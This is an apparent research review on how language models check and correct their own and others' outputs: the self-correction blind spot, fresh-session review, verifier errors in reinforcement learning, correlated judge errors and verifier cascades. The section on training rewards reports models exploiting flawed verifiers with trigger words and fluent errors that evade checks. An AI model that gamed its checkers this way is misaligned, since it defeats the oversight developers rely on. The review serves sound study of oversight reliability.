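Later training produced reasoning models, which often re-examine an answer without being prompted. This training affected their first answers more than their ability to correct them. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models on five mathematical benchmarks and found that the reasoning after a model's first proposed answer mostly repeated or justified that answer. Training on examples with more reflection made the models more accurate, but it did so by improving their first answers. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*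 (2025), DeepSeek-R1's checks after answering corrected only five failed answers, all by changing the formatting.

Training aimed directly at correction has had more success. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) had models critique their own answers, used known answers to select which critiques to train on, and then rewarded useful reflection. Accuracy and the quality of corrections both improved. The gains were small for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the method needs problems with known answers. It also risks making a model so cautious that it tries to correct valid steps.

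### The self-correction blind spot

When a model leaves an error in its answer, it may not know the right answer, or it may know it and fail to use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these possibilities by keeping the question and the error the same and changing only who makes the error. The error appears either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response, which the model then continues. For example, the question might be what 1 + 1 is, followed by a statement from either the user or the model that the answer is 3.

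Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A value of 0 means the position makes no difference, and 1 means the model recovers only from the user's errors. The average across 14 open non-reasoning models was 64.5%.

The test has three parts: 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, 1,313 school mathematics problems into which GPT-4.1 inserted a reasoning error, and 448 harder problems with genuine errors from model-written solutions. The table gives the average share of cases in which the models reached the right answer despite the error.

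| Position of the error | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's response | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Model's response, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Model's response, followed by "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |

Outsiders can't write the start of a response for most closed models, so Tsui could test only a few of them. Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%. It recovered from nearly every trivial error in a user's message but from only 43% of those in its own response.

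Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word contains no information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these errors. Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples, which mostly show polished answers. In five common datasets for training assistants, at least half of the examples contained no word such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one dataset and 170 in the other.

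Fine-tuning supports this explanation. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and the model's blind spot shrank by 76%. On the trivial questions, its accuracy rose from 14% to 62% when the error was in its own response. But its accuracy fell from 80% to 68% when the error was in the user's message, which also makes the blind spot look smaller because it is measured as a ratio.

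Tsui also found a direction in two models' internal activity that distinguishes the user's errors from the model's own. Shifting a model's activity towards the "user" side made it correct more of its own errors. The word "Wait" barely moved the activity along this direction, so it seems to work differently.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better when the error was in their own response. But a model with a small blind spot can still miss many of its errors. A version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a blind spot of only 0.5% on the harder problems, because it recovered from 49% of the errors whether or not they were in its own response. Adding "Wait" brought several ordinary models close to the scores of their reasoning versions, but only at recovering from errors that someone else had inserted.

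Errors that the models had made themselves were much harder to correct. Tsui took errors by three small models, put them in the user's message, and found that the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A model could have caught those errors in its own output but didn't. It may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. The 64.5% therefore measures how much the position of an error matters, but it is a poor estimate of how many real errors a change of position would fix.

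The experiment also doesn't show what would happen if a developer added "Wait" to every answer, because every test item contained an error and the word came immediately after it. In ordinary use, nobody knows where any error is, and the extra reconsideration could turn right answers into wrong ones.

### Review in a fresh session

A user can move an error out of the model's own response by copying the text into a new conversation. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 texts, which included code, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The new session received only the text and a request to review it. Song compared this with three other review methods and ran each method three times. In the table, precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors found,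 and F1 combines the two.

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, two reviews | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), so a user who wants a second review is better off opening a new session. The fresh session's lead over a single review in the same session was small and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

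The first version of Song's paper made the stronger claim that the fresh session beat all three alternatives, but that was true only of the first run. Song later excluded one run of the single same-session review because most of that run's recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. With that run included, the fresh session would have had a significant lead over every alternative.

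The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of context from that of language. The texts were in Korean, and the model reviewed them in Korean in the original session but in English in the fresh ones. English may have helped the model reason, but the scoring program compared its findings with Korean descriptions of the errors, which may have lowered the English reviews' scores. All four methods missed more than 70% of the planted errors, which matters more than the choice of session.

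### A worked pipeline

*VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that sends only suspect claims for revision. It searches clinical notes for six possible symptoms of colorectal cancer and for a family history of the disease. All its parts use the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

1. An extractor answers yes or no for each finding and quotes its evidence from the note.
2. A second component puts each answer into a standard format, without seeing the note or changing the answer.
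3. A verifier checks each "yes" for two things: whether the quotation appears in the note, and whether it shows that this patient has this finding. For each "no", it searches the note for evidence that the extractor missed.
4. A refiner rereads the note for each claim that fails, and keeps or changes the answer. A changed answer goes back to the verifier.

The loop ends when the verifier accepts the claim or the refiner leaves the answer unchanged. After five rounds, the system refers the claim to a person. The verifier passed 3,666 of 4,033 claims at the first check and sent the other 367 (9.1%) to the refiner.

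| Outcome of refinement | Claims | Share of the 367 |
|---|---|---|
| Settled with the label changed | 80 | 21.8% |
| Settled with the label unchanged | 226 | 61.6% |
| Unresolved after five rounds | 59 | 16.1% |
| Processing error | 2 | 0.5% |

Of the 133 final labels that differed from the extractor's, 98 were corrections and 35 were new errors, judged against a clinician's labels. The total exceeds 80, probably because an unresolved claim keeps whichever label it had after the last round. Precision rose from 76.4% to 84.9%, or about 65 fewer false alarms. Recall stayed at about 70%, so the system still missed around 210 of the 702 findings in the notes.

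The verifier's second check, whether the quotation supports the claim, was essential for catching false alarms. In one case, the extractor reported abdominal pain and supported it with a genuine quotation about rectal bleeding. A program that only looked for the quotation in the note would have accepted the claim. Far more claims failed this second check than had missing or invented quotations.

Hooman and colleagues then tried to find the missed symptoms by reviewing the 571 "no" answers on which the extractor had been least certain. Of these, 53 (9.3%) were wrong. By the study's figures, about 6% of all "no" answers were wrong, so selecting by uncertainty was only a little better than selecting at random. The review recovered 5 symptoms and created 35 false alarms. Most of the missed symptoms were outside the selection because the extractor had rejected them with more confidence.

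### Verdicts as training rewards

A verdict can also change the generator itself. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model tries each problem several times, a verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what happens when the verifier is wrong.

A common training method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

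advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose one of four attempts is right. With correct verdicts, the right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong attempt has about −0.6. If the verifier also rejects the right attempt, all four rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the verifier accepts the right attempt and one wrong one, both have an advantage of +1, and training reinforces the mistake as strongly as the correct answer.

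A false rejection can also do harm. If three of the four attempts are right and the verifier rejects one of those three, training makes that answer less likely, but it still reinforces the other two.

When errors are random, Gupta and Joshi summarise their effect with

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

The useful part of the reward is proportional to J, the share of right answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. At J = 0 the rewards carry no information about correctness, and below 0 wrong answers earn more reward on average than right ones. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J was about 0.9. A language model acting as verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.5.

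Random errors often do surprisingly little damage. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. Llama 3.1 8B, however, collapsed when 30% were reversed. False acceptances do more damage than false rejections at the same J. With J at 0.3, a model trained to write code scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors.

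The damage is worse when the generator can learn what causes a false acceptance.

| Verifier error | Result in one of the studies |
|---|---|
| Rejects right answers in unexpected formats | Final score of 51.8, or 54.5 with these rejections repaired |
| Accepts wrong code because the tests are weak | Training reward inflated by 8.4 points, accuracy on new problems almost unchanged |
| Accepts wrong answers that begin with "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off at 64.3% |
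| Accepts wrong answers containing "python" | Accuracy of 0.6%, or 85.6% with a correct verifier |

The last two rows come from the same controlled experiment on arithmetic. The model stopped improving at the task once it could get the reward more easily by using a trigger word. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. Models can also learn to exploit verifiers that nobody has sabotaged. One language-model judge tended to accept responses that opened as if they were about to reason, and after training against it, 94% of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:".

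Training can favour subtler errors by the same mechanism. Suppose a model makes equal numbers of clumsy and fluent mistakes, and the verifier accepts 5% of the clumsy ones and 60% of the fluent ones. Then 92% of the mistakes that earn a reward are fluent. Training discourages most of the clumsy mistakes and reinforces many of the fluent ones, so the remaining errors become harder for that verifier to catch. Similarly, a verifier that checks only final answers rewards a faulty argument that happens to reach the right answer.

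Some evidence suggests that verifiers get worse as generators change. In a study that involved no training, one verifier's false acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models it checked became stronger. In another study, a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria during training. Among the criteria it newly credited, the share that the answers did not actually meet grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. A developer who measures a verifier's error rates only before training could therefore badly underestimate them by the end.

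Gupta and Joshi warn that the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were mathematical.

A small number of trusted labels can help if the developer chooses the right problems to label. A model trained on its own majority answers can collapse because the training reinforces the answers it already gives most often. In one study, obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented this collapse when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they picked them at random.

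## Whether checkers miss the errors that generators make

An earlier example assumed that checks reject 90% of hesitant errors but only 70% of confident ones. Such a gap could have several causes. Suppose the generator has written that exports rose 12% in 2025 when the true figure is 7%, and a second model checks the sentence from memory. It might accept the sentence for any of these reasons:

- Shared ignorance: the checker learned the same wrong figure, or has the same gap in its knowledge, and would have written 12% itself.
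- Self-preference: the checker favours text that it, or a closely related model, produced.
- Wording: the sentence is fluent, detailed or confident, and the checker treats that as a sign of accuracy.

A checker can also be lenient towards every claim, whoever wrote it and however it reads.

These explanations predict different experimental results. If the cause is shared ignorance, the checker should make the same mistake when it answers the question without seeing the generator's answer. If the cause is self-preference, it should accept its own sentence more often than another model's sentence that makes the same mistake. If the cause is wording, rewording the sentence without changing the claim should change the verdict.

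Most studies vary several of these factors at once. A model's own errors are also the ones its knowledge makes likely, and they are written in its usual style. If a model passes its own errors more often than other models' errors, that result therefore doesn't show why.

### Different models, same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the published answers from two leaderboards to measure how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

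| Leaderboard | Models | Options per question | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected if wrong choices were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 4 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 3 to 10, mostly 10 | 42% | 13% |

The 60% figure applies only to the smaller group. Agreement among the 349 models is lower but further above chance, because most of their questions offered nine wrong options. Chance is a weak baseline for both groups. Question writers try to make the wrong options tempting, and some are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would probably agree somewhat more often than chance.

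Models shared more errors when they came from the same company, were built on the same architecture, or were more accurate. In the paper's regression for HELM, two models of average accuracy picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 74% for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a measure that adjusts for accuracy and uses the probability a model gives to each option. It found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable, and that instruction tuning strengthens the trend. Question difficulty could account for part of the trend, because strong models are mostly wrong on hard questions, and a hard question may have one especially plausible wrong answer.

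When a checker shares a generator's errors, it accepts those errors as correct. Kim and colleagues used strong models to judge the others, counting an answer as correct if the judge had chosen it too. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, a weaker model gets 60 right, and both are wrong on 15. If they pick the same wrong option on 9 of those 15, the judge accepts 9 of the weaker model's 40 errors. It also rejects the weaker model's 5 right answers to questions the judge got wrong. The judge therefore accepts 55 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so the weaker model appears to score 64 instead of 60.

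The real judges inflated the scores of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and understated the scores of stronger ones. The only explanation that fits is that the judge and the other model lack some of the same knowledge. The judge answered the questions without seeing anything the other model had written, so neither self-preference nor wording can explain the result.

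Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, provide newer evidence and a better baseline. They compared Jev, the cheap decision model from the cascades described earlier, with three low-priced language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The judges rated texts against written criteria, for example scoring the grammar of a learner's essay on a five-point scale. From each of seven sets of texts, the researchers took Jev's 12 most confident wrong ratings, 84 in all, and checked how the other judges had rated the same items.

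The other judges had given the same wrong rating in 242 of 252 cases, or 96.0%, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. This baseline allows for judges that all mark harshly. If people rated an essay 4 and Jev rated it 2, the baseline is how often another judge gives a 2 to other essays that people rated 4 on the same criterion.

The language models repeated the errors no less often when they reasoned longer, and replacing them with more expensive models from the same companies lowered the rate only to 94.8%. The judges also repeated 86.5% of the most confident errors made by a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, compared with an expected 47.9%. Shared training may contribute to the Decider result, because its developers used a model related to the OpenAI judge to label some of the Decider's training examples.

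The 96% figure comes from a small and unusual sample. Across all of Jev's errors, the excess over the baseline was 19 to 34 points on six sets of texts and about 9 points on the seventh. Some of the confident errors may also not have been errors. Of the 84, 72 came from six sets in which several people had rated each text, and the raters had disagreed on 62 of those 72. The judges may have applied the written criteria more literally than people did. Self-preference is an unlikely cause, since people wrote many of the texts and Jev writes none.

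### A model checking its own answers

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines self-checking in models that answer questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or which side a lesion is on. In its framework, VeriMap, six small open models answered questions from five datasets, and each model then judged each of its own answers in a new conversation, without access to the correct one. The self-correction blind spot, which concerns errors in a model's own unfinished response, therefore can't explain the results.

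On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. They also accepted about 81% of their right ones, judging from the paper's balanced accuracy, so acceptance was only weak evidence that an answer was right. False acceptances were more common than false rejections in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

Much of this is general leniency. In a separate test of one model, Phi-4, the researchers paired each of 255 answers it had accepted with a different answer to the same question, then asked it to judge both. It accepted both answers in 73% of the pairs, and in 63 of the 68 pairs where one answer was "yes" and the other was "no".

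To look for an effect beyond leniency, Jin and colleagues had all six models judge every wrong answer from all six, 122,364 judgments in total, without telling them which model had written each answer. They then estimated how much more readily each model accepted its own errors, after allowing for how lenient it was in general and how convincing each generator's errors were. Every model favoured its own errors, with odds of accepting them between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high as for other models' errors.

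The odds of acceptance are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. If a model accepts 60% of other models' errors, its odds of accepting one are 1.5. Multiplying those odds by 2.3 gives an acceptance rate of about 78% for its own errors, and multiplying by 8.5 gives about 93%.

Jin and colleagues then asked whether the models simply prefer their own answers. On a sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers. For right answers, the gap was 10.5 points. The researchers conclude that a general preference for one's own output cannot fully account for the effect. However, Gemma 4 contributed most of the average 7-point difference between the two gaps, and two of the six models showed a smaller preference for their own answers when the answers were wrong than when they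 were right.

The comparison also does not rule out shared ignorance as a cause of both gaps. A model that answered "left lung" will probably reach the same answer when it checks, and will then accept it whether or not it is right. A better test would compare how often the model accepts its own wrong answer with how often it accepts another model's answer that makes the same mistake in different words. If the rates were equal, authorship would not matter.

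Other experiments in the study suggest shared ignorance. When the models answered the question again without seeing their first answer, they made the same error, or a compatible one, in 79.0% of cases. In a stricter analysis of 1,503 wrong answers, a fresh attempt corrected only 8.3%. The first answer's authorship and wording could not have influenced these attempts. A model that runs with little randomness normally repeats some of its answers, so the result is stronger evidence that a second attempt is a poor check than that the model has a firm false belief.

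Directing the models to the right part of the image did not clearly help either. On a small set of images with expert annotations, marking the relevant region made the models accept slightly fewer answers, both right and wrong. Cropping the image to that region reduced acceptance of right answers by 24 points and of wrong answers by 14, but the sample was too small to show that the models had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

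A further experiment gave the models the missing information. Five small models checked proposed answers about whether a box lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. Half of the proposed answers were correct. The models gave a correct verdict in 48% of attempts with no added fact, 44% when the prompt included a true but irrelevant coordinate, and 57% when it included the coordinate that settled the question. Relevant evidence therefore helped, but the models still failed in 43% of attempts when the prompt contained everything they needed, so missing information explains only part of the problem, at least for these small models.

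The 71% figure also shouldn't be applied to checking in general. Five of the models tested on both medical and everyday images accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often on the everyday images.

Jin and colleagues then put the checker in a five-round loop. In each round, the model judged its current answer in a new conversation, and the verdict and explanation went into the prompt for the next attempt. Of the answers that were wrong at the start, 67% to 96% ended up wrong but accepted, depending on the dataset, and only 1.5% to 5.9% were corrected. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% because the feedback made more right answers wrong than it corrected.

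### Checking one visible difference

Jin and colleagues propose a fix, MirageCheck, which replaces the general question "is this answer correct?" with a narrower one about the image. It re-examines only answers that the ordinary check has accepted, such as an answer that the left lung is affected.

1. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. Say it now answers "the right lung". This rival answer does not count as a vote.
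2. In the Contrast step, the model sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would separate them, such as "On which side is the opacity?"
3. In the Measure step, a new call receives the image and that question but neither answer. It records what it finds, and the system fixes this record.
4. In the Bind step, another call sees the record and the two answers in random order, without knowing which came first, and picks the one that the record supports.

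The system keeps the acceptance if the record supports the original answer and withdraws it otherwise. All the calls use the same model, so any improvement comes from the procedure, not from extra knowledge.

Going by the averages for each model, MirageCheck reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 71.0% to 44.8%, but raised the share of right answers rejected from about 19% to 36%. (The paper's comparison by dataset gives 39.5% for wrong answers accepted.) If 41 of 100 answers are right, roughly the starting accuracy in the loop, the ordinary check accepts about 33 right answers and 42 wrong ones. MirageCheck accepts about 26 of each, so an accepted answer is more likely to be right than before, but the chance is still only about even.

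Stricter checking alone doesn't explain the gain. On one dataset, MirageCheck raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 64.2%, while withdrawing the same number of acceptances at random lowered it to 55.3%. Withdrawing an acceptance whenever a fresh answer disagreed gave 58.2%. The extra computation doesn't explain the gain either. MirageCheck takes about nine calls per answer, but a majority vote over nine ordinary checks accepted 76% of wrong answers, compared with 56% for MirageCheck. That comparison covers fewer than half the test cases because at least one method often failed to return a usable verdict.

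The false acceptance rate rose by 3 points when the researchers let the observer see the two competing answers during the Measure step. This modest effect is some evidence that a proposed answer influences what a model reports seeing, independently of the model's knowledge.

In the five-round loop, MirageCheck reduced the share of initially wrong answers that were falsely accepted at least once from 87.7% to 42.7%. Final accuracy was 41.3%, almost unchanged from the start. The better check stopped the loop from doing harm but did not help the model find right answers. With MedGemma, a model specialised in medicine, false acceptances instead rose on three of the five datasets.

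### Fluent errors and elaborate answers

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge one another's solutions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama 3.1 8B and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B. These are the false acceptance rates mentioned in the discussion of training.

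The same pattern held for nearly all the verifiers, in all three subjects. To keep the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every generator got wrong at least once. Wrong answers to harder problems were not consistently more difficult to reject, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern.

A better generator can therefore gain less from checking than its accuracy suggests. Suppose a weak generator gets 40 of 100 problems wrong and a strong one gets 15 wrong. At the two false acceptance rates above, about 13 of the weak generator's errors and 12 of the strong generator's errors pass the check. The study measured a milder version of this effect with GPT-4o as the verifier. On one group of fairly easy problems, checking reduced the accuracy gap between the 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5.

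Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of mistake. Solutions from weak generators often contradicted themselves, which made the mistakes easy to spot. Solutions from strong generators were more likely to omit a case early on and stay consistent after that. Based on labels from a language model, these surface errors became less common as generators improved.

This is only indirect evidence about wording, because a self-contradiction is a fault in the argument as well as in the prose, and nobody rewrote the solutions to see whether the verdicts changed. Shared ignorance could also produce this trend, since more accurate models share more of their errors. The study's case analysis suggests how. Verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results. When they wrongly rejected correct answers to hard problems, 39% of the checks contained a mistake in the verifier's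 own solution. A verifier that overlooked the same case as the generator would get a matching answer and could miss the error.

A test of wording has to keep the content fixed. Li and colleagues did this in their study of Jev as a judge, using a benchmark called RM-Bench. Each prompt has a better and a worse answer, each written in three increasingly elaborate styles, and the judge has to pick the better answer. With 500 prompts and both orders of presentation, each judge made 9,000 choices.

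When the two answers had the same style, Jev was right 85.4% of the time. When the worse answer was the more elaborate one, its accuracy fell to 76.6%, while GPT-6's fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. The answers' content was the same in both conditions, so shared ignorance can't explain Jev's drop.

On chat prompts, Jev was 10 points more accurate than GPT-6 when the better answer was more elaborate, and 9 points less accurate when the worse answer was. When the worse answer was more elaborate, Jev was also 22 points less accurate on code and 23 on mathematics, but about as accurate as GPT-6 on harmful requests that the model should refuse. Jev also makes more high-confidence errors on these misleading pairs (see the discussion of cascades).

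Elaboration differs from stated confidence, since a short answer can be certain and a long one can be full of caveats. To test stated confidence, an experimenter would give a checker the same false claim in versions such as "exports rose 12%", "exports clearly rose 12%" and "exports may have risen 12%". The last version complicates the comparison, because hedging changes what the sentence asserts, so a checker could reasonably judge it more leniently. RM-Bench also uses pairs of answers, and a checker that prefers the more elaborate answer in a pair won't necessarily accept an elaborate answer on its own.

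Style experiments also do not isolate familiarity. A language model gives high probability to text that resembles its own, so if checkers score probable text more highly, they will tend to favour their own output without recognising it. Apparent self-preference would then be an effect of wording. An experiment could separate the two by comparing the checker's own output with text from other models that it assigns equal probability.

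A claim whose wording resembles its source can also mislead a checker. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to compare claims with documents, then sorted its errors. On general claims, the most common error was to accept a claim because it shared words with the document. In one case, the model accepted the claim that a football manager felt his defender should have had a free kick before conceding a penalty. The document contained matching phrases but did not support the claim.

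Relying on matching words can also cause false rejections. In another of their examples, a larger verifier rejected the claim that water boils at 100°C because the document gave the temperature as 212°F. The small model's most common type of error varied by subject. On scientific claims, 41% of its errors came from excessive caution, such as rejecting a claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the document did not mention the number of genomes. On mathematical claims, 43% came from faulty arithmetic. These percentages describe one very small model, and the researchers note that a larger one might make different errors.

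### Why measures of overlap disagree

Not every study finds that strong models fail together. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell if a research report or a coding agent's work meets a stated requirement. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding. The researchers call this surprisingly low and conclude that such models are not interchangeable as checkers.

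The models seemed to apply different standards. On coding work, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini and Claude sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini became more permissive and often accepted partial reasoning, while Claude remained strict about facts and formatting.

These percentages look far smaller than Kim and colleagues' 60% or Rao and Callison-Burch's 96%, but they measure different things. Suppose two checkers each judge 1,000 claims as true or false, each is wrong on 80, and they are both wrong on 22 of the same claims. Researchers could report any of these figures:

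| Measure | Result | Expected from independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claims on which the verdicts agree | 88% | 85% |
| Shared errors, as a share of all errors by either checker | 16% | 4% |
| Share of one checker's errors that the other repeats | 28% | 8% |
| Same verdict when both are wrong | 100% | 100% |

Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This measure is useful for questions with several wrong options, but for yes-or-no verdicts it is always 100%, because there is only one wrong answer. It also excludes every question that either model gets right. Partly for this reason, the 60% figure is compatible with Tan and colleagues' finding that a second model consistently repeated only 9.6% of the first model's self-consistent errors.

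Peng and colleagues do not define their overlap, but the second measure in the table is a natural reading. Their three models had average balanced error rates of about 7% on research reports and 13% on coding. If errors were independent and those rates were close to the ordinary error rates, the expected overlap would be about 4% and 7%, so the reported 16% and 21% would be three to four times the chance values. If the overlap is instead the share of one model's errors that another repeats, the chance values are about 7% and 13%, and the reported figures exceed them by less. On either reading, the models' errors are correlated, but each model still avoids most of another's errors.

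A low overlap between two checkers' errors can also hide the errors that matter most for targeting. A strict checker errs mostly by rejecting requirements that the work meets, and a lenient one errs mostly by accepting requirements that the work doesn't meet. These two kinds of error fall on different requirements, so they cannot coincide. Two checkers could therefore have a low overall overlap and still pass nearly all the same faults. Peng and colleagues' coding data contain 698 requirements that the work met and only 145 that it did not, so false rejections could dominate the overall figure. Measuring overlap separately for false acceptances would be more informative.

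Wrong labels inflate the measured overlap between checkers' errors. If a benchmark marks a true claim as false, every checker that judges the claim correctly will appear to make the same mistake. Suppose that, for the two checkers above with 80 errors each, 30 of the 1,000 labels (3%) are wrong, all on claims that both judged correctly. Each checker would then have 110 apparent errors, 52 of them shared, and the measured overlap would rise from 16% to 31%.

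This probably explains part of the gap between the studies. Peng and colleagues had two groups label every item separately, then re-examined the roughly 10% on which the groups disagreed. Rao and Callison-Burch used existing human ratings, and most of the confident errors they could check were on texts the raters had disagreed about. Li and colleagues found an extreme case of the same problem when they reviewed apparent errors shared by Jev and GPT-6. The evidence failed to support 24 of the 26 labels.

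The task also makes a difference. Peng and colleagues' checkers had the full report or record of the agent's work, so they rarely needed outside knowledge. Their errors came mainly from how strictly they read a requirement, which developers can set differently in each model. Kim and colleagues' models had to answer from what they had learned, often from similar training data. A publisher should expect more shared errors from a checker that works from memory than from one that reads the trade ministry's review.

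## Adding checks that fail in different ways

A publisher can add another check to catch errors that the first one misses. How much this helps depends on how many of those errors the new check catches. The cascades described earlier saved money by sending only uncertain cases to a second checker. Here, every output goes through every check to catch more errors.

### When every check must pass

Suppose a system returns an answer only if k checks all accept it. Let p be the share of candidate answers that are right and q the chance that a check accepts a wrong one, and assume for now that right answers always pass. If the checks err independently, a wrong answer passes all of them with probability q^k. The chain's reliability, meaning the share of returned answers that are right, is then

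p / (p + (1 − p)q^k)

With half the answers right and q = 0.3, one check gives a reliability of 77% and five give 99.8%.

But q is only an average. Each check removes more of the errors that are easy to catch, which leaves a harder set for the next one. Suppose 50 of 100 wrong answers are clumsy and pass a check 10% of the time, and the other 50 are fluent and pass 50% of the time. The first check passes 5 clumsy answers and 25 fluent ones, for the expected total of 30. Five-sixths of the remaining wrong answers are fluent, so the second check passes 13 of them instead of the 9 that independence predicts. After five checks, about 1.6 wrong answers remain, more than six times the predicted 0.24.

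Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives the general formula. If a is a particular wrong answer's chance of passing a check, the average of a^k over all wrong answers replaces q^k:

reliability = p / (p + (1 − p) × average of a^k)

From the second check onwards, this average is larger than q^k unless all wrong answers are equally hard to catch. The correlation between two checks' verdicts on the same wrong answer measures how much a varies:

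r = (average of a² − q²) / (q(1 − q))

In the example, r is (0.13 − 0.09) / 0.21, or 0.19. The average of a² is the share of wrong answers that pass two checks, so checking each answer in a set of known wrong answers twice is enough to estimate r.

The table shows Han's main example, in which half the answers are right, q and r are both 0.3, and a varies across wrong answers according to a beta distribution. The last column follows from the same formula.

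| Checks | Reliability if independent | Reliability with r = 0.3 | Chance that a remaining wrong answer passes the next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 51% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 62% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 69% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 78% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 87% |

With five checks, the system returns about 20 times as many wrong answers as it would if the checks failed independently. This difference doesn't appear in the first row, so a developer who tests a single check and extrapolates will be too optimistic.

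If some errors always pass, reliability also has a ceiling. Let b be the share of wrong answers that every check accepts. Even an endless chain can't do better than

p / (p + (1 − p)b)

If half the candidate answers are right and b = 10%, the ceiling on reliability is 0.5 / 0.55, or about 91%. A better generator raises the ceiling. If 90% of the candidate answers were right, the ceiling would be 98.9% with the same blind spot.

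False rejections can make a long chain harmful. In another of Han's examples, wrong answers behave as in the table, but each check accepts only 67% of right answers on average. Reliability rises from 69% with one check to 79% with five, then falls to 62% with twenty. A long enough chain would return mostly wrong answers, because some wrong answers almost always pass a check and very few right ones do. Even at the peak, the five-check chain rejects 82% of right answers.

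Han tested the theory only on synthetic data. A model fitted to eight verdicts on each of 4,000 simulated answers predicted a reliability of 95.4% after five checks, and the true figure was 95.3%. This shows the estimation works when the theory's assumptions hold, but real checkers may not meet them. The ceiling is also much harder to estimate than the correlation. With five verdicts per answer, errors that always pass look almost the same as errors that pass 97% of the time, although the ceiling is 91% in the first case and 100% in the second. Han could distinguish them with 50 verdicts per answer.

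### What a panel's vote is worth

Correlation also weakens a panel that decides by majority vote. Score each judge 1 for an error and 0 for a correct verdict. Let v be the variance of that score, and r the average correlation between two judges' scores. (This r covers every kind of error, while Han's covers only verdicts on wrong answers.) The average score of n judges has variance

v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

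For m independent judges the variance would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Every judge counts in full when r is 0, and the whole panel counts as one judge when r is 1. Adding judges can never raise m above 1/r.

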